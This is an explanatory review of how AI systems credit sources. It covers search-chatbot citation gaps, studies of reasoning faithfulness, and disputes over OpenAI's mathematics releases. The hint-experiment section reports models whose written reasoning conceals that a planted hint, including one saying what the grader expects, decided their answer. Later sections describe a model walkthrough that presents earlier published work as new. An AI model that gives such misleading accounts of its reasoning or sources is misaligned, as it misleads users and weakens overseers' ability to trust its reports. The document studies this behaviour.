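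A small manual check by Liu, Zhao and colleagues is more informative. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 generate 3,000 ideas, each starting from a recent conference paper. With help from another model, Claude Opus 4.6, they selected 400 that looked new at the time. For each of these, Opus had found none of the idea's contributions in the closest earlier papers and at least one in a later paper. Annotators then read 45 of the 400 ideas alongside the 20 most similar earlier papers. They judged that 17 had already been done, meaning that one of the papers had the same core problem and core approach. Adjusted for how the 45 were chosen, this result suggests that about 40 percent of the 400 were not new.

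The figure is surprisingly high for ideas that had been selected for novelty. It is also rough, because only one annotator read each idea and such judgments are difficult. In one respect the annotators had an easier task than Gupta and Pruthi's experts, because they were given the likely sources. For these reasons, the two figures don't establish that the rate has risen from 24 to 40 percent. But the result is no evidence that newer models have stopped presenting published work as new, and it shows that another model's judgment that an idea is new isn't enough to establish that it is.

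To find out whether the rate has changed, researchers would have to repeat Gupta and Pruthi's procedure on proposals from older models, newer models and people, without telling the experts who or what wrote each one. The experts would also need to score every proposal they received.

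## Do models credit what they have just been given to read?

A model may fail to credit an idea from its training because it never learned whose idea it was. That can't explain a failure to credit a document that a search tool has just fetched or a user has just pasted in, since the text includes the title and often the author's name.

### Pages read and not cited

Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, studied 13,929 answers that chatbots with a search tool gave in March and April 2025. The answers came from LMArena, a website where visitors put the same question to two models and compare the results. The researchers calculated an attribution gap for each answer, which is the number of relevant pages in the system's search log minus the number of pages it cited. They ignored links to pages that weren't in the log.

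Thirty percent of the answers cited nothing. In about half of these, the log listed no pages, so the model presumably answered from memorised knowledge. In the other half, the system had read at least one relevant page but credited none. The last row of the table, derived from the study's counts, covers only this second group.

| | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Sonar (Perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
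| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Median pages read | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Cited nothing, share of all answers | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Cited nothing, share of answers with at least one page read | 2% | 88% | 9% |

Gemini seldom credited a page even when it had read several. The data came through the companies' programming interfaces, so people using Google's own apps may have seen more links. Sonar usually cited something but read far more than it cited. Strauss and colleagues say it typically read about ten relevant pages and cited three or four, although the median number cited in their results is five.

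GPT-4o had the smallest typical gap, zero, but that may be because its log is incomplete. If a system reads ten pages, cites two and logs only those two, its measured gap is zero instead of eight. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trims its logs in this way. Seven percent of GPT-4o's citations pointed to pages missing from the log, and in limited testing OpenAI's own search interface showed far more page visits. Neither observation is conclusive, since the model could have cited some of the missing pages from memory, but they are reason enough not to rank GPT-4o above the other two.

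A model can read a page without using it, so Strauss and colleagues overstate the problem when they call the gap between pages read and pages cited "ecosystem exploitation". Five of the ten pages Sonar read may have repeated the other five, and scholars aren't expected to cite every article they open. A large gap is a reason to look at the uncited pages, but an outsider can do that only if the log is complete.

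The researchers also compared pairs of systems on the same question and estimated how many extra citations each system gave for every extra page it read. The figure ranged from 0.19 to 0.45, and both extremes were versions of Sonar. So one company's design choices more than doubled the rate at which reading turned into credit. (These models are now out of date, and the percentages shouldn't be carried over to current products.)

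### How assistants source the news

Journalists can judge whether a story is credited correctly without seeing a log, because they often know where it came from. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public media organisations in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news.

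In the study, 31 percent of the answers had serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or incorrect attributions), according to the summary in AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. Counting other faults, such as factual errors, 45 percent had at least one significant problem. Gemini did worst, at 76 percent, largely because of its sourcing, according to EBU (2025). If the journalists rated equal numbers of answers from each assistant, the other three averaged about 35 percent. Gemini's poor result here makes it less likely that its record on LMArena was due only to a quirk of the programming interface.

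Bad sourcing can misdirect credit as well as remove it. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists invented links, sourcing claims that nobody can verify, and incorrect attribution of syndicated stories. An assistant might, for example, credit a newspaper that only reprinted a news agency's report. A reader who follows the link will find the claim there, so the citation supports the claim but credits the wrong newsroom. The same thing happens when a research tool cites a tutorial for the clustering method and leaves out Lin, Trivedi and Sun.

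The journalists work for organisations that want credit, which may have made them strict. But a citation could satisfy them without being faithful, because a finished answer doesn't show which pages the assistant relied on. The study followed a first round that the BBC published in February 2025, and it found some improvement. Its figures still appear to be the latest, since Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) quoted them in July 2026.

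### Citations that follow the wording

A system can also cite a document that it read but did not rely on. Wallat and colleagues looked for this by planting phrases from a model's answers in other documents. The phrases were fragments such as "Emperor penguin", which added almost no support for the claim. The researchers chose Command R+ partly because they expected systems of its type to be relatively faithful. Some other systems write the answer first and then search for documents to cite, so their citations are post-rationalised by design, however well they support the text.

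Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a smaller model. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. When they asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

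Khan and Bhuyan also corrected a flaw in the original scoring. Wallat and colleagues counted only the cases in which the planted phrase reappeared in the new answer, which was 63 to 70 percent of them. Khan and Bhuyan found that the phrase came back in 60 to 74 percent of answers even when nobody had planted anything, because the model tended to repeat itself, so they scored every case. This is another reason to prefer their much lower rates for relevant, uncited documents over the original ones, at least for the model they tested.

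Khan and Bhuyan conclude that a citation helps readers find an answer's wording but doesn't reveal where the answer came from. They acknowledge that citing the cartoon passage might count as following instructions, because the model was told to answer only from the passages and, after the planting, that passage did contain words from the claim. That defence is weak in the Ledger case, because the four words don't mention the film and a much better source was available.

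A more serious doubt concerns the label "post-rationalised". When a citation moves, the model may have answered from memory, or it may have taken the answer from the article about Ledger and then attached the wrong number. The article loses its credit either way, but the remedies differ. In the first case the model should indicate that it answered from memory, and in the second it only has to cite the article correctly.

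Training models to give more accurate answers doesn't seem to make them better at crediting sources. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Two of them moved their citations about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often. A change of about seven percentage points would probably have shown up. This isn't surprising, since the reward for a correct answer didn't depend on which passage the agent cited.

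### Which papers shaped the idea

Research ideas are a better test than facts such as Ledger having played the Joker, for which nobody is owed much credit. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) gave open models a topic in machine learning and the titles and abstracts of eight papers, and asked for a research idea in four parts: a motivation, a core idea, an approach and a plan for testing it. The papers first appeared between January and July 2026, after the release of the main models in the study, so those models couldn't have memorised them, although they may have learned similar ideas elsewhere.

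To estimate influence, the researchers ran a leave-one-out test on the papers, but they kept the text of the idea fixed and compared the model's predictions for each word fragment:

influence of a paper on one part = average of JS(predictions with all eight papers, predictions without that paper)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The average covers all the word fragments in that part of the idea. In 79 percent of ideas, only one or two papers had the top scores across all four parts. So a system that read eight papers and cited the two that mattered most would have an attribution gap of six, but might still have given proper credit.

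Wang and colleagues then asked the models to list their sources for each part. The list included the top-scoring paper in 77.6 percent of 11,200 parts. That figure means little by itself, because a model that listed all eight papers every time would score 100 percent, and one that always listed the same few prominent papers could score well without distinguishing one idea from another.

So the researchers checked each idea's top-scoring papers against the lists for the 19 other ideas that the same model had produced from the same eight papers. These borrowed lists included the top paper in 53.0 percent of parts, compared with 77.6 percent for the idea's own list. Much of the 77.6 percent therefore reflects habits that apply to any idea from those papers, such as listing the most relevant one. The remaining 25 points depend on the list belonging to the idea. When the models had to name sources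 while writing the idea, the rates were 71.9 percent for the idea's own list and 48.4 percent for borrowed lists, which is almost the same difference.

The swap also guards against a bias in the influence scores toward the first paper in the prompt. In four of the models, that paper received 22 to 35 percent of the total influence, compared with an equal share of 12.5 percent. A model that just favoured the first paper would do as well with borrowed lists as with its own.

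But the swap doesn't show how a model produces its list. The model might reread the finished idea and pick out the papers that resemble it, as a human reader could, without any access to what influenced the text. That may be good enough for giving credit, since the list would still name the people whose method appears in the idea, but it would be a poor basis for the stronger claim "I took this from them". The score also doesn't penalize false attribution, so a list can include the top paper along with several that contributed nothing.

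One omission is hard to excuse because GLM-4 took the name of its method from the paper it left out. Its idea was titled "Indra Representation Hypothesis for Generative Model Alignment Across Modalities", and one of the eight papers in its prompt was "The Indra Representation Hypothesis for Multimodal Alignment". That paper had 83 percent of the influence on the approach, while the three papers the model listed had 10 percent together. A user who trusted the list would credit the wrong people for the method.

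In another case that counted as a miss, two papers were almost tied, at 36.7 and 36.6 percent, and the model listed only the second. A careful author would have cited both, because both contributed to the idea. Wang and colleagues instead present the case as a near-agreement that they scored harshly.

The influence scores are uncertain. They correlated at 0.45 with human ratings of each paper's contribution, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the human raters' scores correlated with one another at only 0.36. The method needs access to a model's probabilities, so this part of the study used only open models, all of medium size.

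### When the prompt contains the answer

Other experiments give the model a suggested answer instead of a document. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a note that, say, a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the note influenced it. The researcher then checks whether the reasoning the model writes before its final answer acknowledges the note.

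Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such hints could change a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two newer models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25 percent of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39 percent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews both studies and repeats the experiment on 12 open models.

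This research mostly concerns safety, because developers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning. But leaving out the hint is also a failure of attribution. Suppose the chatbot owner pastes in meeting notes in which a colleague recommends the clustering method. The model replies that it compared several methods and found clustering best, when without the notes it would have recommended something else. The colleague gets no credit, and the owner believes she has two independent opinions in favour of clustering when she has only one. If the colleague was wrong, the model's apparent reasoning makes the mistake harder to catch. A student who looks up the answer in the back of the textbook and then writes a proof to reach it gives her teacher the same false impression, even if every step is valid.

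The harm is smaller if the user typed the suggestion herself and remembers it, and larger if it was somewhere in a long document or if she forwards the answer to someone who never saw the prompt.

Young asked models 498 questions with six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the suggested answer, and in 69.7 percent of those its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, nearly twice its result in the earlier study. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed in the meantime.

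The results also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, checked whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer. A second method accepted any passage with certain keywords, such as a mention of the professor, and sent the rest to three other models. The table gives the percentage of influential hints that each method counted as acknowledged. It omits a sixth kind of hint, which only reordered the options.

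| Planted hint | Main judge | Keyword method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4 | 88.4 |

Of these hints, the professor's is the closest to an idea that deserves credit, and it is the one the two methods disagree about most. Apparently, the models nearly always mentioned the professor somewhere in their reasoning but, about half the time, presented the answer as if it rested on other grounds. A reader can learn from the mention that someone else holds this view, but not that the model would have answered differently without the hint.

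Most of these acknowledgements did not appear in the final answer. In a rougher count based only on keywords, about 87.5 percent of cases had an acknowledgement in the reasoning and 28.6 percent had one in the answer. The figures were 93 and 0 percent for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 99 and 80 percent for Qwen3.5-27B. The figure for answers matters more for credit because many people read only the answer.

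Young thinks models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement. That is possible, but he told them to select exactly one answer and didn't ask for an explanation, so they may have left out sources because they were following his instructions.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends models on different grounds, arguing that written reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. For example, a hint might prompt a model to look harder at option C and find real arguments for it, which the model then reports accurately. This is a fair objection to treating every failure to mention a hint as deceptive reasoning. It is a weaker excuse for not crediting the hint, because a scholar who follows up a colleague's tip and finds good evidence is still expected to thank the colleague.

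People usually owe credit for help, so hints that point to wrong answers are an odd way to study it. Young also describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Some of these omissions may be justified, since a model that could have solved the puzzle unaided needn't credit the hint. Even so, the pattern is the reverse of what honest attribution requires. Perhaps the model mentions bad hints more often because they conflict with the rest of its reasoning.

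### Asking for sources

Models name their sources fairly often when asked, and much less often otherwise. When asked, Wang and colleagues' models listed the most influential paper for more than three-quarters of the parts they had written. Without a request, most of the acknowledgements in Young's experiment appeared only in the reasoning, and Gemini's answers on LMArena usually had no links. Berman and colleagues found the same pattern with memorised knowledge when they tested GPT-5.1 on quotations. These results come from different models on different tasks, so measuring the effect of asking would require giving one model the same documents with and without a request for sources.

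Models don't always name what influenced their answers, even when asked. When Zhou and colleagues required models to name what their answers depended on, every model left out many of the suggestions that had decided its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a plausible reason into three models' own reasoning. When later asked about the resulting answer, the models disclosed that reason in 14 to 71 percent of cases.

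These results probably differ from the 78 percent because the models were asked a different question. To list the papers behind a research idea, a model can compare the idea with the eight abstracts in front of it. To report whether a suggestion decided its answer, it would have to compare that answer with the one it would have given without the suggestion, which isn't in the text. If this is right, models are better at recognising whose idea an answer contains than at explaining how they reached the answer.

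The first ability is more useful for giving credit. If the chatbot owner has given a model eight documents, she should ask, "Which of these describes this method, and whom does it credit?" rather than "Did you get this from one of them?", because she can check the answer to the first question by opening the document.

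## What happened when AI discoveries turned out to rest on earlier work?

Most readers learn about an AI company's discovery secondhand. Staff turn the model's output into a paper, and then somebody turns the paper into an announcement. Credit can be lost at either stage, even if the model's output cited its sources.

### Google's AI co-scientist

In February 2025 Google announced AI co-scientist, a system of agents that proposes research hypotheses. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had tried it on a question whose answer they had found in the laboratory but not yet published. The question was how certain pieces of parasitic DNA had spread to so many species of bacteria. The team had found that these pieces build their own protein shells and attach them to tails from various viruses, and that the tail determines which species they can enter. Within two days the system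 ranked the same explanation first among its hypotheses.

Google described this as an independent proposal, though it added that the system could draw on decades of published research. The BBC reported in its headline that AI had cracked in two days a problem that took scientists years. New Scientist then reported that the system had received a 2023 paper by the same group about how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. In 2023 the researchers thought the tails came only from viruses in the same cell. The system's contribution was to drop that restriction, which it may simply have overlooked. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces.

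That is a useful step, but much smaller than the headline implied. The earlier paper was the group's own, so nobody lost credit to a stranger, but the public got a false picture of how much the system had started with. A leave-one-out test on the 2023 paper would have helped, although the model might also have memorised that paper in training.

### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers used GPT-5 to search for existing work on them. Mark Sellke, one of the researchers, wrote that they had found solutions to ten problems the site listed as open. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems.

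Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had found published papers that he didn't know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Weil deleted his post. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

The model had correctly found the papers that deserved the credit, which is the step where the novelty checks on AI research proposals usually fail. Sellke's phrase "listed as open" was accurate too. Weil introduced the error when he retold the story, so a better model would not have prevented it.

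A later count suggests how often "open" Erdős problems have already been solved. In January 2026 Tony Feng and colleagues, working with Google DeepMind, reported running a Gemini system on 700 problems from Bloom's list and settling 13. Eight of those already had solutions in the literature, and the other five solutions appeared to be new. Feng and colleagues warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a known proof without identifying it as known. These were mostly obscure problems that few people had kept track of, so the share that had already been solved is not a good guide to famous ones.

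### The ten advances of August 2026

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results by an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. The announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Critics soon objected to that statement and to how OpenAI had credited earlier work.

The release had several parts, and the objections concern different ones. Astra produced the mathematical arguments. OpenAI's staff used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, which came to 249 pages according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. The model also translated each proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Finally, OpenAI released a walkthrough of how the ideas came together. The programmer Willison (2026)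 explains in the blog post *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the model reconstructed this account from reasoning that OpenAI did not publish.

| Document | Who wrote it | What critics objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | OpenAI | "No progress" for at least a decade |
| Manuscripts | OpenAI staff with Astra | Poor citation of recent ideas, and new ideas buried among routine ones |
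| Walkthrough | Astra | A technique from 2016 appears as a new step |
| Lean proofs | Astra | Nothing about credit, which Lean doesn't check |

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that attribution "should honestly reflect how a result was produced", and that claiming human authorship for a proof by an AI system would be misleading. These statements concern how to divide credit between OpenAI's staff and its model. The company also took responsibility for the proofs' correctness and expressed respect for the signers of the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics. It did not commit to crediting the people whose work the proofs built on.

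### A group that is not sofic

The most celebrated of the ten results concerns groups, which are collections of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can imitate every finite part of its multiplication table as accurately as one likes. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and for more than 25 years nobody knew of a group that lacked this property, until Astra constructed one.

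The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest, where Gábor Kun works, explains how the proof uses his earlier results. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that the group is sofic. Finite networks then approximate part of it, a subgroup with a rigidity condition called property (T).
2. By a theorem of Kun's, small changes break these networks into pieces that are each very well connected.
3. Astra's new method matches the pieces with one another and extracts a single well-connected approximation.
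4. A theorem by Kun and Andreas Thom then applies. It forces any group that commutes with the first one to have good finite approximations of its own.
5. Astra chose the construction so that a known group, Thompson's group V, sits in that position. V has no such approximations, so the original group can't be sofic.

Steps 2 and 4 rest on the 2016 and 2019 papers that critics pointed to, and OpenAI's manuscript names both theorems as the main inputs to this part of the proof. The Rényi Institute reported this on 4 August, two days before the manuscript revision listed by MathWorld, Weisstein's online encyclopedia, so the credit apparently was not added in response to the criticism.

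Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that the two papers show mathematicians had not reached a stalemate. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas correctly, and he blamed the announcement on a "big PR machine" that wants to sound as impressive as possible.

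OpenAI could defend its wording, though only weakly, by pointing to the phrase "on the main result". Neither Kun nor Thom had produced a non-sofic group, so in a narrow sense the main question was as open in 2025 as in 1999. But most readers would conclude that the field had been stuck, when two of the proof's main ingredients were no more than about ten years old. The Next Web, perhaps unintentionally, was safer in saying that each problem had been open for at least a decade.

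Fournier-Facio was less impressed by the result once he read it as he would a human's paper, and Scientific American describes it as existing ideas pasted together. That description undersells step 3, which was new and connected two theorems that nobody had managed to connect before. Thom called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

### When the new part is hard to find

Another of the ten results concerns how fast two players' chance of success falls when they must win many copies of a game at once. The players share quantum particles but cannot communicate. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved that their chance falls at least at a polynomial rate, and OpenAI's proof establishes the much faster exponential rate.

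In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) writes that the proof starts where his paper left off and goes beyond the limits of his strategy. He objects that the manuscript dwells on standard set-up and then introduces the crucial step deep in its fourth section, as if it were obvious, though he does not complain that he went uncredited. Yuen says that when a human writes like this, he becomes suspicious about what the author is trying to hide.

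Readers can't give credit correctly unless they can tell which parts of a work are old and which are new. Presenting a borrowed step as new takes credit from its author, and readers who see a new step presented as routine can't tell whether it has an author at all. Yuen suspects that operator theorists collectively knew many of the tricks. A colleague sent him the write-up a couple of days before the release, so he could have said this earlier, but he was too busy to look.

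Which earlier work deserves credit also depends on the particular proof, so an author can't simply copy the reference list from one proof of a theorem to another. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who had another company's model, Claude Fable, try the same ten problems without internet access. Fable solved five within a day, but Alpöge thought its argument was essentially the same as Astra's for only one of them.

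### The sphere-packing complaint

The sharpest complaint came from Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University. It concerns OpenAI's result on how much of a space equal balls can fill without overlapping. The result improves the best known upper limit in high dimensions, and Miller says he is "deeply impressed" by it.

The proof uses a method by Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies, which turns a suitable function f into an upper limit. Let f̂ be the Fourier transform of f, which describes f as a combination of waves. In n dimensions, f has to satisfy three conditions for some distance r:

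- f(0) = f̂(0), and this value is not zero;
- f(x) ≤ 0 whenever x is at least r away from the centre;
- f̂(t) ≥ 0 everywhere.

If it does, no packing can fill a larger share of space than

(π^(n/2) ÷ (n/2)!) × (r/2)^n

A smaller r gives a better limit. Finding one is difficult because the conditions restrict both f and f̂, and changing one changes the other.

The Mellin transform is a way to relate the two. It turns f into a weighted total for each number s:

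M_f(s) = ∫ f(x) x^(s−1) dx, taken over all distances x from 0 to infinity

Cohn and Miller (2016), in *Some properties of optimal functions for sphere packing*, applied this transform to Cohn–Elkies functions. They used the following identity, where Γ is a standard function that extends factorials to numbers between the whole numbers:

M_f̂(s) = π^(n/2−s) × Γ(s/2) ÷ Γ((n−s)/2) × M_f(n−s)

So a total for f immediately gives one for f̂. Cohn and Miller, who were studying the best functions in 8 and 24 dimensions, had noticed that some of the numbers describing these functions seemed to be simple fractions, such as −27/10. Using the transform, they put this pattern in a broader setting and conjectured a further value, 1/15.

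Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, criticizes the beginning of the walkthrough. He thinks the first page should have introduced the work of Cohn and his collaborators earlier, so that readers could tell which ideas were theirs. Near the top of the second page, he found the Mellin transform "presented as the first new innovation of the present work". He writes that OpenAI did not cite the 2016 paper, and he stopped reading at that point.

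This shows how a text can cite earlier work and still give it too little credit. A reader who sees the Cohn–Elkies method credited to Cohn will assume that whatever follows without a name is new, so the citation makes the next step look more original than it would without any citations. Crediting the method to Cohn and Elkies also gives no credit to Miller, who was not an author of the paper that introduced it. One sentence would have fixed both problems: "Cohn and Miller applied the Mellin transform to these functions in 2016, and here it serves to bound the density in high dimensions."

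### How serious was the omission?

Scientific American reports that OpenAI's proof "hinges on" an argument from the 2016 paper. Miller's written complaint is milder, comparing OpenAI to an academic who "claims a stunning new result, while plagiarizing less-critical details". Cohn and Miller introduced the identity as "a short calculation" and referred readers to a textbook for it. They can claim the idea of using it on these functions, though for a different purpose from OpenAI's. That deserves a citation, but it is a much smaller debt than the one to Kun and Thom for the group theory proof.

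Miller writes that the 2016 paper "was surely used in training" and asks what else could explain the similarity. But the transform is a standard tool, so a model that had learned the textbook identity might have applied the transform to Cohn–Elkies functions without drawing on the paper.

Miller's complaint doesn't depend on how Astra reached the idea, though. Scholars cite earlier work they should have found, even if they reached the same idea independently. When Miller searched Google for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform", the 2016 paper was the first result. An hour later, OpenAI's posting ranked above it. Someone searching for the technique's origin may now find the later source first.

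The form of the walkthrough makes this mistake likely. It is a model's story of how it found a proof, so every step appears as something the model thought of next. "Then I tried the Mellin transform" could be an accurate report of the model's reasoning, but readers will take it to mean that nobody had tried it before. It is fair to attribute the false impression to Astra, the model that wrote the story. OpenAI chose to publish the story as an account of the discovery, and it could have checked each supposedly new step against the literature.

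Miller considered whether OpenAI had been careless or whether its system had digested the literature too thoroughly to find the right citations. He wrote that he would like to believe the second explanation. But in Scientific American he accused OpenAI of running roughshod over earlier work "in a deliberate way" and called the problem "completely systematic". Two pages of one document aren't enough to show that the problem was deliberate or systematic. Carelessness fits the evidence well enough, especially since the same team had credited Kun and Thom.

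### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI changed the "no progress" sentence in its announcement, and Scientific American judges the new wording more accurate. A spokesperson said the company takes responsibility for the correctness of the results and was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". OpenAI also planned "small updates" to the paper that week, and the revision followed on 6 August. Miller added a note to his complaint on 16 August saying he still had no response.

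The statement leaves out the main point of the dispute. Miller and Fournier-Facio wanted OpenAI to follow the standards for credit, and neither had said that the proofs were wrong. Referees often ask human authors to add missing references before a journal accepts a paper. OpenAI told the press first, so mathematicians pointed out the missing references in public afterwards.

Later authors have started to sort out the credit themselves. *The half-rate linear programming bound for binary codes is 1/2 − 1/π*, a September 2026 paper on a related problem, traces recent progress on the Cohn–Elkies problem to a connection with an uncertainty principle. It cites works from 2003 and 2019 for this alongside OpenAI's, which shows that OpenAI contributed to a line of work already under way.

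OpenAI had handled an earlier result better. In May 2026 it announced that a model had disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the company published experts' comments along with the result. Mathematicians explained that the general approach was not entirely new and traced one step to an idea of Michel, Soundararajan, Ellenberg and Venkatesh. They still called the method "clever" and "elegant", so knowing its sources evidently didn't make it less impressive to them.

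Thom has since asked whether his private chats with ChatGPT contributed to the group theory proof, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest*. His question, like the later disputes over the Navier–Stokes equations and a bacterial enzyme system, concerns unpublished work, which no literature search could have found.

### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model. They covered 372 results from about 4,000 problems the company had given the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI said a single agent had produced almost all of the results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

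Mathematicians found mistakes quickly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors in less than 24 hours. By 8 October, OpenAI had revised more than a dozen others, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge. About 42 percent of the manuscripts had their main result formalised in Lean.

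All these figures measure correctness, not how well the manuscripts credit earlier work. A borrowed lemma passes a Lean check as easily as an original one. Any careful reader can spot a wrong sign, but only someone who already knows a source can notice that it is missing. Miller needed only two pages to notice because the missing source was his own paper.

There is some reason to expect more omissions in October than in August. OpenAI's staff had prepared the August manuscripts, and Fournier-Facio acknowledged that they had tried to attribute ideas properly. Giving 722 manuscripts the same attention would take a huge amount of work. But a model that writes a manuscript can also search the literature for it, and reading a sample of the 722 would be enough to learn whether this model did that well.

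### From cases to a rate

The public cases show that credit has gone missing, but two disputed results out of ten don't establish a rate of 20 percent. Famous problems attract expert readers who know the literature, so an omission there is more likely to be noticed. In obscure fields, the only person who could recognise a borrowed idea may never read the manuscript. The ten results were also selected from a larger set of attempts, as Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success.

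The October release is a better basis for an estimate because it is large and public. Researchers could apply Gupta and Pruthi's procedure to a random sample of the manuscripts, mixed with human papers on similar problems. The experts should record separately whether each fault is in the proof's citations or only in what OpenAI wrote about the proof.

Such a study would have to count missing credit separately from lack of novelty, because credit can be missing even when a result is new. Bloom, who had objected strongly to the Erdős claim, called the August results "big news". Kun and Thom wrote a follow-up paper on non-sofic groups that month, and in October Thom and a co-author presented another example.

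## Can a developer show that a model did not use someone's unpublished work?

Anyone can compare an AI system's proof with a published paper. But if the earlier work exists only in drafts that a researcher gave to a chatbot, the company that runs the chatbot holds most of the evidence, and its own discovery may be the one in question. Two such disputes began in September 2026, one involving OpenAI and the other Anthropic.

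### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Since the 1930s mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The Euler equations are a simpler version without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out a fluid's motion.

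Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they extensively used Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They proved that the Euler equations can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Buckmaster says they had been putting all their drafts into Codex.

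OpenAI then proved that the full Navier–Stokes equations can blow up under a smooth force. The main dates, mostly from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), are these:

- **15 August:** Buckmaster and Alpöge have their breakthrough.
- **28 August:** OpenAI starts training a new internal model.
- **1 September:** OpenAI hears a rumour that two Millennium problems have been solved, and sets the model to work on all the open ones.
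- **5 September:** The model's agents find the Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first of them started.
- **6 September:** OpenAI finishes checking the proof in Lean and contacts the two mathematicians.
- **7 September:** They publish their Euler result, along with Buckmaster's account of events.
- **8 September:** OpenAI publishes its proof.

Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about the pair's progress and then adopted their method, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. He is more cautious about whether OpenAI used their drafts. He asked OpenAI whether its model had access to the pair's Codex sessions or had learned from them in training. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. In a passage quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I.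 May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, he writes that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and isn't accusing anyone.

The two sides also describe the negotiations over credit differently. OpenAI says it believed the pair had solved Navier–Stokes too, so it offered a joint announcement recognising their priority. According to Willison's summary, OpenAI offered either to wait for Buckmaster to publish or to let him write the paper on OpenAI's result, but would not invite Alpöge as a co-author because of his employer. OpenAI now recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with an outside force.

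### What OpenAI's two statements cover

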